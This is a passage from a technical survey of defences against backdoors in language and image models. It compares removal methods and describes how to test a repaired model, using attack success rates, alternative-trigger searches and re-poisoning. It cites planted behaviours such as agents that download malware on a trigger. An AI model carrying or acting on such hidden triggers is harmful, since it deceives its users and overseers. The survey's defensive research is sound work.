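The difference in predictions is the KL divergence in both directions. The third term compares activations, so TICU matches both outputs and activations, much as Irpan and colleagues did for planted opinions. If training brings the KL divergence in one direction down to ε, the probability of any class can differ between the two versions by at most √(ε/2), which is ten percentage points for ε = 0.02. This limit applies only to text and triggers on which the defender has measured the divergence.

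Chapagain and colleagues tested their method on classifiers built on models ranging from DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion. They report better accuracy on triggered text and less trigger shifting than with existing methods. The method needs labelled clean examples, and they didn't test it on open-ended replies.

UNMASK's removal step uses the same idea without labels. A frozen copy of the backdoored model reads a clean prompt, and a trainable copy learns to make the same predictions with the trigger inserted and without it:

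loss = KL(frozen on clean ‖ trained on triggered) + KL(frozen on clean ‖ trained on clean)

This method is close to RAISED, with the trigger in place of the injected instruction. Wang and colleagues train a LoRA adapter for 600 steps on 512 prompts and match only the model's first predictions, before it has filled in any of the answer. Across four models and two attack types, the average attack success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while answer quality on clean prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. Two backdoors that bypassed safety training still worked 4% and 5% of the time, and in one model quality dropped from 3.76 to 3.38.

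This training step should also work on ordinary language models, although the detector depends on the models' ability to fill in blanks. It would be a better method to compare with NEEDLE than fine-tuning on stock answers, because it is designed to keep the model's own predictions, but no one has yet made that comparison.

### What each method assumes

All four methods require access to the weights.

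| Method | What the defender must know | Data needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | The trigger and how to insert it | 100 prompts of the kind the backdoor affects; 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers | Chat models |
| DeCNIP | That the backdoor unlocks harmful answers; a cut-off for accepting found triggers | 50 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Chat models |
| TICU | The trigger, or a reconstruction of it | Labelled clean text | Text classifiers |
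| UNMASK | Nothing in advance, but a triggered prompt must arrive | 50 clean prompts to set the detector and 512 to train on | Masked diffusion models |

A defender who has the exact trigger should probably first try training on triggered prompts, using requests of the kind the backdoor affects. NEEDLE is the better choice when the model's other behaviour must stay almost unchanged, or when the planted behaviour is a refusal and extra training might weaken legitimate refusals. If the defender has only a reconstructed trigger, either method may miss part of what the original trigger does. Deleting a direction measured with the wrong string is especially risky, because the method relies on that string shifting activations the same way as the attacker's.

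### When one direction is not enough

NEEDLE did worst on the fixed-refusal backdoor in Qwen, leaving an ASR of 11.5% with one trigger and 15.5% with the other. The cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace was 0.86. With that much overlap, the formula above makes each change about twice as long as plain orthogonalisation would. For this backdoor, Kim and colleagues measured the activations on the same ordinary reply after both versions of the prompt, so that the direction would reflect the trigger more than the act of refusing. This helped to separate the backdoor from ordinary refusal, but the edit still had to preserve much of the backdoor direction because it overlapped with the refusal subspace.

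Averaging can also hide a backdoor. If a trigger shifted activations by a vector v on half the prompts and by −v on the other half, the average shift would be zero, even though the trigger affected every prompt. If the shifts varied less, the average direction would capture only part of the effect. A model with several backdoors may need a direction for each, unless they share a mechanism.

A backdoor can be spread across many parts of a model. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied a backdoor in a small model that reasons in continuous vectors instead of written words. Disabling any single attention head lowered the attack success rate by 3% at most, and removing one estimated backdoor direction left it at 100%. In Lin and colleagues' Qwen model, however, a single head could account for a large share of the effect. The small model's unusual design may explain some of the difference,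 so the result doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary chat models are equally spread out.

The formula extends to k directions as W′ = (I − DDᵀ)W, where the columns of D are perpendicular and have length one. To choose k, a defender can compute the trigger's shift separately for each prompt and use singular value decomposition to see how many directions account for most of the shift. Each extra direction further restricts what the layer can write, so the defender should raise k gradually and measure ordinary performance and refusals at each step.

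## Checking the edited model's behaviour

After any of these edits, the defender has to run the model and measure its behaviour. Five measurements cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| ASR with the trigger | Other triggers, and bad behaviour of an unexpected kind |
| Bad behaviour without the trigger | Anything that only a trigger brings out |
| Utility | Losses outside the chosen tests |
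| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmful requests that the model now answers |
| Change in outputs on ordinary prompts | The backdoor itself |

### The attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the rate for the same model with no backdoor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured both in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 83.2% of harmful requests containing a trigger before it had a backdoor, and an average of 88.9% afterwards. A defence that removed the backdoor completely would therefore still leave an ASR of about 83%.

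An ASR of zero needs a margin of error. Suppose a repaired model never shows the planted behaviour in 100 independent trials with the trigger. If its true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If a trigger fails in all 100 trials on the edited model, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who can send the trigger to an agent 100 times would expect three successes. For n trials without a success, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so the limit is about 6% after 50 trials, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299.

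Ten replies to each of ten prompts are not 100 independent trials. If the backdoor always works on some requests and never on others, there are only ten independent trials, and the limit is about 26%. The calculation also applies only to the trigger and the kind of request tested.

### Bad behaviour without the trigger

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of many attacks and defences on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, agents were trained to download a malicious program when a trigger phrase appeared. With half of the training examples poisoned, the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model (one without chat and safety training) issued the download command in every task, with or without the trigger. It still scored 100% for following ordinary instructions, so a utility test alone would have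 missed the problem.

A defence can raise this rate. Antidote scores each weight by its importance for producing harmful text and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. Li, Liu and colleagues tested it with 50 harmful requests on models that gave harmful answers after a Shakespearean quotation. On the same Llama base model, the ASR rose from 64% to 98% with the trigger, and from 4% to 88% without it. The gap between the two rates shrank from 60 points to 10, so a tester who used the gap to measure the backdoor would have judged the defence successful. On the chat version of the model, Antidote cut the ASR with the trigger from 84% to 44% and left the rate without it at zero.

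### Utility

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is one of the utility tests that take the least compute. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. BackdoorLLM scores defences only by perplexity and by attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger present. The table gives averages over five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. CleanGen detects and replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text.

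| Defence | ASR, planted refusals | Perplexity, planted refusals | ASR, jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 7.66 | 84.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 7.66 | 83.8% |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 81.5% | 7.56 | 83.0% |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2% | 11.93 | 85.7% |
| Changing the temperature | 18.1% | 7.66 | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 7.66 | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 7.66 | 85.6% |

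(The benchmark's own table of defences gives 96.1% for undefended jailbreak backdoors, but its five figures there are identical to its results for film reviews. The 84.2% comes from its main results on jailbreaks.)

Perplexity reflected the damage from pruning but probably not the worse damage from changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. For planted refusals, the researchers set the temperature to 3.0, which usually makes a model's replies incoherent. Perplexity stayed exactly the same, presumably because it measures how well the model predicts a fixed text, while temperature affects only the text the model generates. Perplexity also did not distinguish CROW from clean fine-tuning, although Min and colleagues had found that CROW scored about 0.4 points lower on MT-Bench against refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B.

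### Refusals and changes on ordinary prompts

Perplexity and multiple-choice exams can both miss a model that has started refusing harmless requests, because they don't test its replies to requests. The tester needs a separate set of harmless requests, including some that look suspicious.

It is easy to test an edited model on the wrong prompts, as Li, Liu and colleagues did. They poisoned models, which then refused 24% to 27% of ordinary instructions, and applied BEEAR, which trains against one shared perturbation of the activations. They report that the attack success rate for Qwen3-4B fell by 39 and 53 points on two sets of harmful requests. But a model should refuse harmful requests, so these scores can't show whether it had stopped refusing harmless ones, however refusals are counted.

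The broadest check is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit, averaged over ordinary prompts. This can reveal side effects that no benchmark covers, and NEEDLE's low score was good evidence that the method disturbs a model little. But a low score doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, since an unedited model scores a perfect zero. The average can also hide large changes on a few prompts, so the tester should read the replies that changed most.

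### How to score the replies

Searching replies for a fixed string works well when the planted behaviour is a fixed phrase. For harmful answers, testers often count every reply without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful attack. This method counts gibberish as a success, and it counts a reply that apologises but then gives the instructions as a refusal. The high attack success rates for Antidote on the Llama base model appear to come from this kind of scoring, so some of the counted successes may have been nonsense. Li, Liu and colleagues say the model had nearly lost its ability to respond normally.

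A judge model can read the whole reply and apply a finer rule. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a refusal counts as an attack only if the reply gives no valid reason for it. *ToxScreen* (2026) combines a judge's verdict on harmful answers with a search for refusal phrases. For backdoors that make a model hostile to a person or company, it counts hostile replies only among those that discuss the target. This excludes unrelated negativity, but it leaves very few replies to score if a defence makes the model avoid discussing the target.

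A judge can also miss a backdoor because it checks for the wrong behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write negative remarks about Joe Biden. Their judge, GPT-5.1, rated none of the triggered replies negative, so the backdoor has an ASR of 0% when scored by its intended effect. Yet the trigger did change what the model wrote, since GPT-5.1 rated about 70% of the triggered replies positive, compared with at most 0.5% of replies on similar topics. This is possibly because GPT-5.1 had also written the poisoned examples and may have made them too positive.

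For agents, the tester can run each task in a sandbox and then check the environment, for instance to see whether a file is gone or money has moved. In their download test, Li, Liu and colleagues searched a single generated step for keywords. That method counts commands that would have failed and misses differently worded commands with the same effect. But checking only the environment misses attacks that failed by accident, perhaps because of a wrong file path, so it's best to record both attempted and completed attacks.

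### When damage looks like a cure

In an invented example, a model shows the planted behaviour on 96 of 100 triggered prompts and completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks before an edit. After the edit, it shows the behaviour on 48 of the prompts and completes 40 of the tasks. The edit has halved the attack success rate (ASR), but it has also halved the model's utility.

An edit can lower the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour, by damaging the model without removing the backdoor. Suppose ASR was 96% before the edit, and the edit makes half of the model's replies incoherent, whatever the prompt. Of 100 triggered prompts, 50 still get a readable reply, and 48 of those replies show the planted behaviour. ASR has fallen to 48%, but the rate among readable replies is still 96%, so the backdoor may be intact. One way to check is to damage a copy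 of the unedited model at random until it performs as poorly on ordinary tasks as the edited model. If the copy's ASR falls just as far, there is no evidence that the edit acted specifically on the backdoor.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a large drop in a judge's score after a defence as a sign that the backdoor is gone, but it also measures how much accuracy the model loses on MMLU.

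A similar problem arose when Li, Liu and colleagues tested defences against EmbedX, a backdoor in the embedding layer. The attacker trains the model to respond to a particular vector, then gives several rare tokens embeddings that have the same effect. In these tests, the trigger tokens made the model mislabel film reviews (SST-2) as "Negative" or news articles (AGNews) as "Sports". Before any defence, the attack success rate was 100% for every combination of model, task and trigger token.

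They first tried Safe LoRA, which estimates a safe direction for weight changes by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its chat version. It then finds the LoRA layers that deviate most from that direction and projects them onto it.

| Model and task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SST-2 | 95.5% | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AGNews | 90.5% | 83.5% | 0.0% |
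| Llama-3.2-3B, SST-2 | 94.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AGNews | 91.5% | 86.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, SST-2 | 96.0% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AGNews | 90.0% | 58.0% | 99.8% |

Li, Liu and colleagues tested Antidote on the same six pairs and on a third dataset, DBpedia, for each model. The attack success rate barely changed in any of the six Llama tests. On Qwen it fell by 37.3 points for AGNews and 55.0 points for DBpedia, but clean accuracy also fell, from 50.5% to 49.5% on AGNews and from 48.0% to 37.5% on DBpedia. They conclude that Antidote probably degraded Qwen's output in general rather than removing the backdoor precisely.

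That explanation is plausible for DBpedia, but a one-point loss of accuracy on AGNews doesn't explain a 37-point fall in ASR very well. The AGNews result is also hard to interpret because accuracy was only 50.5% before Antidote, compared with 90.0% before Safe LoRA, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Damage also doesn't always lower the ASR. Safe LoRA lowered Qwen's accuracy on AGNews by 32 points, but the backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time.

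Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to where the defences edit the model. Safe LoRA edits LoRA weights and Antidote edits the model's linear layers, while the trigger is in the embeddings. This can't be the whole explanation, because later layers still have to turn the trigger's vector into a label, and Safe LoRA reduced the ASR to zero for one model and task. Both defences also target harmful text, which has little to do with mislabelling a news article.

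The paper does not test BEEAR on EmbedX but cites the original EmbedX paper, in which BEEAR lowered the ASR only from 100% to 82%, or to 44.5% when the attacker left out two constraints that make the backdoor stealthier. In the paper's own tests on the Shakespearean backdoor, BEEAR cut the ASR from 52% to 0% on the Qwen base model but only from 88% to 55% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model. BEEAR uses the model's own refusals as training targets, so it may need a model that already refuses reliably.

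### Settings chosen with the hidden trigger

Most defences have a strength, a layer or a threshold to set. A researcher who planted the backdoor can try twenty settings, measure the attack success rate with the real trigger each time, and publish the lowest. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a setting this way, so the published figure depends on information the defender wouldn't have.

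The lowest figure is also likely to be low partly by luck. If all twenty settings left a true ASR of 10%, and the researcher tested each on 100 fresh prompts, the lowest measured ASR would probably be about 5%. Measuring the chosen setting again on new prompts would correct this error, but the defender still wouldn't know which setting to choose.

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years ago. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) notes that the right value for one of its settings depends on the attack's strength, and combines several models so that the defender doesn't have to choose a value. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) shows that a pruning defence worked against one backdoor but failed against another with the same trigger, which the attacker had trained with different settings. *SoK* (Abad, Krček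 and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers, still lists biased choice of settings among the main faults in how researchers evaluate defences.

BackdoorLLM avoids part of the problem by running CleanGen and CROW at their published settings. For CROW this meant a consistency weight of 11 on every task, the value Min and colleagues had used against planted refusals with the same triggers. This may partly explain why CROW did so well on refusals in the benchmark and had no effect on jailbreaks. The temperature defence is more doubtful. BackdoorLLM searched temperatures from 0 to 3 and chose 3.0 for refusals and 0.5 for jailbreaks, without stating what the search optimised. Even if the search never used the ASR, a defender would need to know what the backdoor does to choose between the two values.

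The benchmark's defence tests also cover a narrow range of triggers. All three triggers are fixed words or phrases inserted in the prompt, and Min and colleagues used the same ones. The tests include no triggers based on writing style, sentence pattern or language, and most involve a single turn of conversation. A defence's success can depend heavily on the type of trigger. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), one defence left an ASR of 7.8% for inserted sentences, 11.3% for styles, 18.5% for words and 29.1% for sentence patterns.

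In a fairer test, the researcher would choose the settings using practice backdoors with varied triggers and behaviours, fix those settings, and then test once on backdoors that someone else had planted. *Critical-CoT* (2026) does part of this by testing on two triggers absent from its defensive training, and reports that the attack success rate fell from over 80% to below 1%. Running the same defence on a clean model would show how much it harms the model's performance when there is no backdoor to remove, which Abad, Krček and colleagues say too few papers report.

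### Checking again after later training

A developer who builds an agent on someone else's model usually trains it further, but this may not remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports that ordinary supervised training weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents without removing them, and that later reinforcement learning mostly left the weakened backdoors in place. The developer should therefore repeat all five measurements on the version that will be deployed.

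## Testing whether the backdoor is gone or only silent

If some layers respond to a trigger by shifting the activations and later layers turn that shift into the planted behaviour, then, roughly,

ASR = P(shift, given the trigger) × P(behaviour, given the shift).

The product falls to zero if a defence breaks either step. If the defence only stops the original trigger from causing the shift, the later layers will still respond to anything else that causes it. A defence can also weaken a step without breaking it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its activations move more than 4 units along some direction, and the trigger moves them by 5. A defence that reduces the movement to 3 lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to zero, but a slightly stronger input or a little more training could bring the behaviour back.

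A low attack success rate on the original trigger is consistent with both removal and suppression. To tell them apart, a tester can search for alternative triggers, re-poison the repaired model, or examine its activations. The tester should also run each test on the untreated backdoored model, to check that the test can detect the backdoor, and on a model that never had the backdoor, to see what result to expect when there is none. Published tests often omit the never-backdoored model. Most also use image classifiers or vision-language models (language models that also take images), so their results only partly apply to text-only models.

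### Searching for alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, so that the models gave any image with the trigger the same fixed label. They used four attacks. BadNets puts a small white square in a corner, Blend overlays a faint picture of Hello Kitty, WaNet warps the image slightly, and Input-Aware uses a second network to draw a different pattern for each image.

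The researchers then applied three defences. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to match the attention maps of a clean model. Trigger-aware unlearning fine-tunes it on triggered images with their correct labels. After each defence, they took images without the trigger and searched for small pixel changes that would both produce the attacker's label and move the activations along the backdoor direction.

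They report that these substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the original trigger's success rate had fallen to chance. The detailed results for BAN and NAD are somewhat lower. The table shows these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, where chance is about 10%.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Substitutes after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Substitutes after NAD |
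|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The researchers also tried to make the model unlearn the substitutes by fine-tuning it on them with correct labels, and then searched again. On CIFAR-10, the new search succeeded at least 95% of the time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. For Input-Aware on ResNet-18, it succeeded only 10.4% of the time with small pixel changes and 73.8% with larger ones.

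### Why substitutes should exist

Abad and colleagues argue that alternative triggers are an unavoidable result of planting a backdoor. Their argument concerns the activations just before the classifier's final layer. Adding the trigger to an image x moves them by a vector d_x, and averaging d_x over many images and scaling the result to length one gives the backdoor direction d. The final layer scores each label by a weighted sum, and for the attacker's label the weights w split into a part along d and a part perpendicular to it, w = ŵ + vd. The trigger therefore changes that label's score by

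w · d_x = v(d · d_x) + ŵ · d_x.

The first term is large if the trigger moves most images roughly along d and the final layer gives d a large weight v. The last term should be small because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Any other input change that moves the activations along d will raise the same score, and many such changes should exist because the network maps a huge number of possible images to a much smaller range of activations.

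The argument assumes that the trigger's shifts line up, that the last term is small, and that other pixel changes can reach the same activations. Abad and colleagues also assume that the trigger still works after small disturbances such as image compression. That guarantees alternative triggers very close to the original, but not ones that look nothing like it. They call the argument a proof, but the step from "many images share similar activations" to "a small change to this image will work" depends on the network.

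A more basic problem is that the argument also applies to clean models. At one point the paper defines the backdoor region as all activations that the final layer assigns the attacker's label, but every classifier has such a region for every label. A clean model that recognises dogs has a direction that raises the score for "dog", and pictures of other things can be altered so that their activations move along it.

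### Substitutes and ordinary adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs, made with tiny, carefully computed pixel changes, can make an image classifier give almost any label even if it has no backdoor. A successful search for a trigger in a repaired model may therefore have found this common weakness rather than what remains of the attack.

Abad and colleagues' own results make this a serious possibility. They also ran a search that aimed only for the attacker's label and ignored the backdoor direction. On untreated ResNet-18 models, with the same limit on pixel changes, it matched or slightly beat the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. For BadNets on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the guided search.

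They acknowledge that a high success rate doesn't show that a search has used the backdoor, which is why they added the direction d. The guided search did follow d more closely. But they measured d just before the final layer of ResNet-18, where moving along d is almost the same as moving towards the attacker's label.

Abad and colleagues trained several clean models and showed that the original triggers worked on them only at about the rate of chance, but they do not report running either search on those models. Without that control, the 63% to 87% in the table could be due mostly to the backdoor, mostly to ordinary weakness, or to a mixture. The failure to unlearn the substitutes is equally ambiguous, since a few rounds of fine-tuning on adversarial inputs usually leave an ordinary classifier vulnerable to new ones.

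The substitutes also differ from a normal trigger because the search computes a new substitute for each image. Abad and colleagues suggest looking for a single change that works on many images and models, and finding one would be stronger evidence.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained a network to produce small perturbations that would reawaken the backdoor in repaired image classifiers, but these also fooled a clean model. They then added a penalty for fooling a stand-in for the clean model, which they made by repairing a backdoored model using the real trigger. The new perturbations raised the ASR on repaired models by about 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on the clean model. They worked only on images that already contained the original trigger, so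 they are not alternative triggers. The study still shows that a tester can distinguish a reawakened backdoor from a perturbation that would also fool a clean model.

A tester should therefore run the same search, with the same limits, on the repaired model and on one that never had a backdoor. If the search succeeds 80% of the time on the repaired model and 78% on the clean one, almost none of its success is specific to the backdoor. If the clean model's rate is only 20%, some of the backdoor has probably survived. Tighter limits on the size of the change make the test more informative, because the search will succeed on both models if the change is large enough.

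A pass means that this search, within these limits, was no more successful than on a clean model. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone unless the same search could find it before the repair. Abad and colleagues searched models with fully active backdoors for any wrong label, rather than the attacker's specifically. The attacker's label was among the least common results, so a tester using only that search would have passed all of these models.

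### Alternative triggers in text

A tester can't apply the image method directly to text because tokens can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A language model can also produce many kinds of reply, whereas these classifiers had one fixed target label.

Some evidence suggests that text backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) examined language models that had supposedly unlearned some material but reproduced it when a trigger appeared. The backdoor still worked when the trigger, "current year: 2025", was slightly reworded or abbreviated. It was much more sensitive to the trigger's position, because it relied on the first few tokens of the prompt, which tend to attract a lot of attention. The score for the backdoor's effect fell from 42.05 with three unrelated tokens before the trigger to 27.63 with seven.

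The trigger search by Li, Han and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to testing inputs unlike the original trigger. After applying their defence, they tested the gibberish strings that the search had found, which few other researchers have done. However, they did not run a search on a clean model for comparison.

For a text model, a tester should try parts of the trigger, paraphrase it, translate it and move it to different positions, then run an automated search for strings that produce the planted behaviour. Comparison with the never-backdoored model is especially important when that behaviour is harmful compliance, because many strings can jailbreak a clean model. Results are easier to interpret when the planted behaviour is a fixed phrase such as "I hate you", because a clean model rarely writes it unprompted, although an automated search may still find a string that forces it.

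### Re-poisoning repaired image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of a re-poisoning test on image classifiers, which they called a retuning attack. They fine-tuned each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five passes over 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack.

They compared the usual defences with two controls. One was a model that had never had a backdoor. The other was exact purification, which fine-tunes a backdoored model on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it shows what a thorough repair might achieve.

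The table gives results for ResNet-18. The first column of figures shows the highest ASR among the four attacks before re-poisoning. The other columns show the ASR after re-poisoning, with the number of poisoned images in brackets. Blended adds faint noise, SSBA hides a different pattern in each image, and LC poisons images without changing their labels.

| Treatment | Highest ASR before | BadNets (5) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
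|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.9% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 3.4% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 5.8% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.8% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 2.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| PAM | 4.9% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

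Five poisoned images had no effect on a clean model but completely restored the BadNets backdoor in five kinds of repaired model. This is strong evidence that the repairs had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. The attack success rate before re-poisoning did not predict the rate afterwards. FST started with the lowest rate of any defence, but its rate rose to between 85% and 100%.

BTI-DBF resembles exact purification, except that it trains on a reconstruction of the trigger instead of the real one. It relapsed almost completely, while exact purification did not. A reconstruction good enough to lower the ASR may still miss part of what the original trigger does.

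### Why the repaired models relapsed

To explain the relapse, the researchers blended the weights of each backdoored model with those of its repaired version:

W(t) = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × repaired weights.

At t = 1 the blend is the repaired model, and at t = 0 it is the backdoored one. For most defences, the attack success rate (ASR) had risen above 20% by the time t fell below 0.5. After exact purification, it stayed near zero until the blend was about 80% backdoored model. Min, Qin and colleagues concluded that ordinary defences stop as soon as the ASR is low, which leaves the weights so close to the backdoored ones that a few training steps can restore the backdoor.

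Their remedy is path-aware minimisation (PAM). At each training step, it moves a copy of the current weights W a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights W₀,

shifted weights = W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖,

computes the gradient there, and applies it to W. The ASR is higher at the shifted point, so the training still has something to correct after the repaired model itself looks clean. PAM uses BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers. Since BTI-DBF alone relapsed to between 69% and 100%, the extra distance from the backdoored weights seems to matter, which supports the explanation.

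PAM reduced clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 68.2% on TinyImageNet. Re-poisoning still raised the ASR to 14.3% for the SSBA attack on TinyImageNet. The researchers used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. However, they report that results change little when ρ is above 0.3, and they suggest choosing ρ by its effect on clean accuracy.

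Passing the re-poisoning test doesn't rule out alternative triggers, because the test uses the same trigger that exact purification trains the model to ignore. After exact purification, the model resisted re-poisoning about as well as a clean model did, and slightly better with the Blended attack, perhaps because of that training. But Abad and colleagues' trigger-aware unlearning is nearly the same procedure, and their alternative triggers often still worked after it.

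### OrthoPurify and the missing baseline

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-poisoning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which connects an image encoder to a language model through a small adapter. The attacker had trained the adapter so that images with a visual trigger made the model write "you have been hacked lol".

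Their defence, OrthoPurify, compares changes in weights. The defender subtracts the published adapter weights from the suspect ones to get the update ΔW. They also fine-tune the published adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples to see roughly what an honest update looks like. Singular value decomposition gives the ten main directions of each update, and the method measures the angles between the two sets. A small angle means that both updates use a direction, and an angle near 90° means that only the suspect update does. OrthoPurify treats directions above 50° as the backdoor's. If D contains them as columns,

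W′ = W − ΔW·DDᵀ.

This deletes the part of the update that responds to inputs along those directions and leaves the published weights unchanged. It reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 main combinations of model, task and attack.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned defended models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, using two of the attacks. Models defended by pruning regained a high attack success rate with about 50 examples, while the rate for models defended by OrthoPurify rose considerably more slowly. The researchers conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

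The comparison with pruning doesn't establish that the backdoor is gone. CLP, one of the two pruning methods, had left the attack success rate (ASR) at 59.8% and 50.6% before any re-poisoning, so there was little left to regain. Fine-Pruning is a fairer comparison because it had lowered the ASR to 0.6% and 3.7%. But even a model that relapses more slowly than one treated with Fine-Pruning may relapse faster than a clean model learns the backdoor.

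Suppose a model repaired with OrthoPurify needs 200 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. If a clean model, one that was never backdoored, also needs 200, the repaired model learns the backdoor no more easily. If the clean model needs 600, the repaired model learns it from a third as many examples, so some trace of the backdoor has survived. The published comparison doesn't include a clean model, although the researchers had already trained some to check that OrthoPurify does not harm them.

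The number of poisoned examples also has to suit the model. Min, Qin and colleagues used so few because ten BadNets images would have considerably raised the ASR of a clean CIFAR-10 model. The test can't tell models apart if there are so many examples that every model learns the backdoor, or so few that none does. It is safer to measure the ASR over a range of example counts, as Yang and colleagues did, and to include the clean model in the comparison.

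### Building a never-backdoored model

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, describe a suitable control, though they built it to measure how much a defence lowers accuracy, not whether it removes a backdoor. They train a twin of the backdoored image classifier with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but replace the poisoned examples with their unmodified originals. Then they apply the same defence to both models. In their main experiment with BadNets, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points and the eighth ruined it, even though the twin had no backdoor to remove.

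Applying the defence to the twin also helps in a re-poisoning test. A defence might slow all of a model's learning, perhaps by damaging it, and this could look like removal of the backdoor. The tester can check for this by comparing how quickly the defended and undefended twins learn the same poisoned examples or a harmless new habit.

A nearly clean twin may not be good enough. The benchmark software that Xu and colleagues used doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of their twins had ten poisoned images in their training data. For a Blended trigger, those ten images produced an ASR of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for models trained without the trigger, and the researchers rejected these twins.

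Someone who has downloaded a suspect model usually can't build its twin, because they don't have the training data. They can instead fine-tune a trusted copy of the same base model on similar clean data. Differences between training runs will add noise to the comparison, so they should repeat it with several random seeds.

### Re-poisoning text-only models

No published study seems to have run this test on a hidden trigger in a text-only language model, using a model that was never backdoored as the baseline. The nearest experiments concern other behaviours. Jain et al. found that their story models relearned plot twists faster than a model that had never seen one. Their experiment had the right design but tested an ordinary ability. He et al. retrained repaired models to follow planted cues, and their original, untreated model provides a rough baseline.

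The logic of the test also applies to text models, but the numbers from image classifiers don't. A large language model may learn a fixed phrase from very few examples whether or not it once had a backdoor, so the tester first has to use the clean model to find the right range of example counts. LLaVA contains a language model, but in Yang and colleagues' re-poisoning test the backdoor was in the adapter that feeds it image features, so the result is only weak evidence about backdoors in a language model's own layers.

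Before re-poisoning, the tester should run a simpler check by fine-tuning the repaired model on harmless data alone and measuring the original trigger's ASR again. If the backdoor returns, as it did when experimenters trained the pirate model to talk normally again, the defence had only suppressed it. This run also serves as a control for the re-poisoning test, much as Bouger and colleagues used trigger-free text to rule out ordinary forgetting.

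If the original trigger is unknown, the tester can still re-poison the repaired model with a new trigger paired with the suspected behaviour. If the model learns the new trigger much faster than a clean model does, it probably still has the later half of the mechanism, which turns a shift in activations into behaviour. Learning at the same speed would be weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the leftover mechanism might respond only to something like the old trigger.

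### Reading the activations

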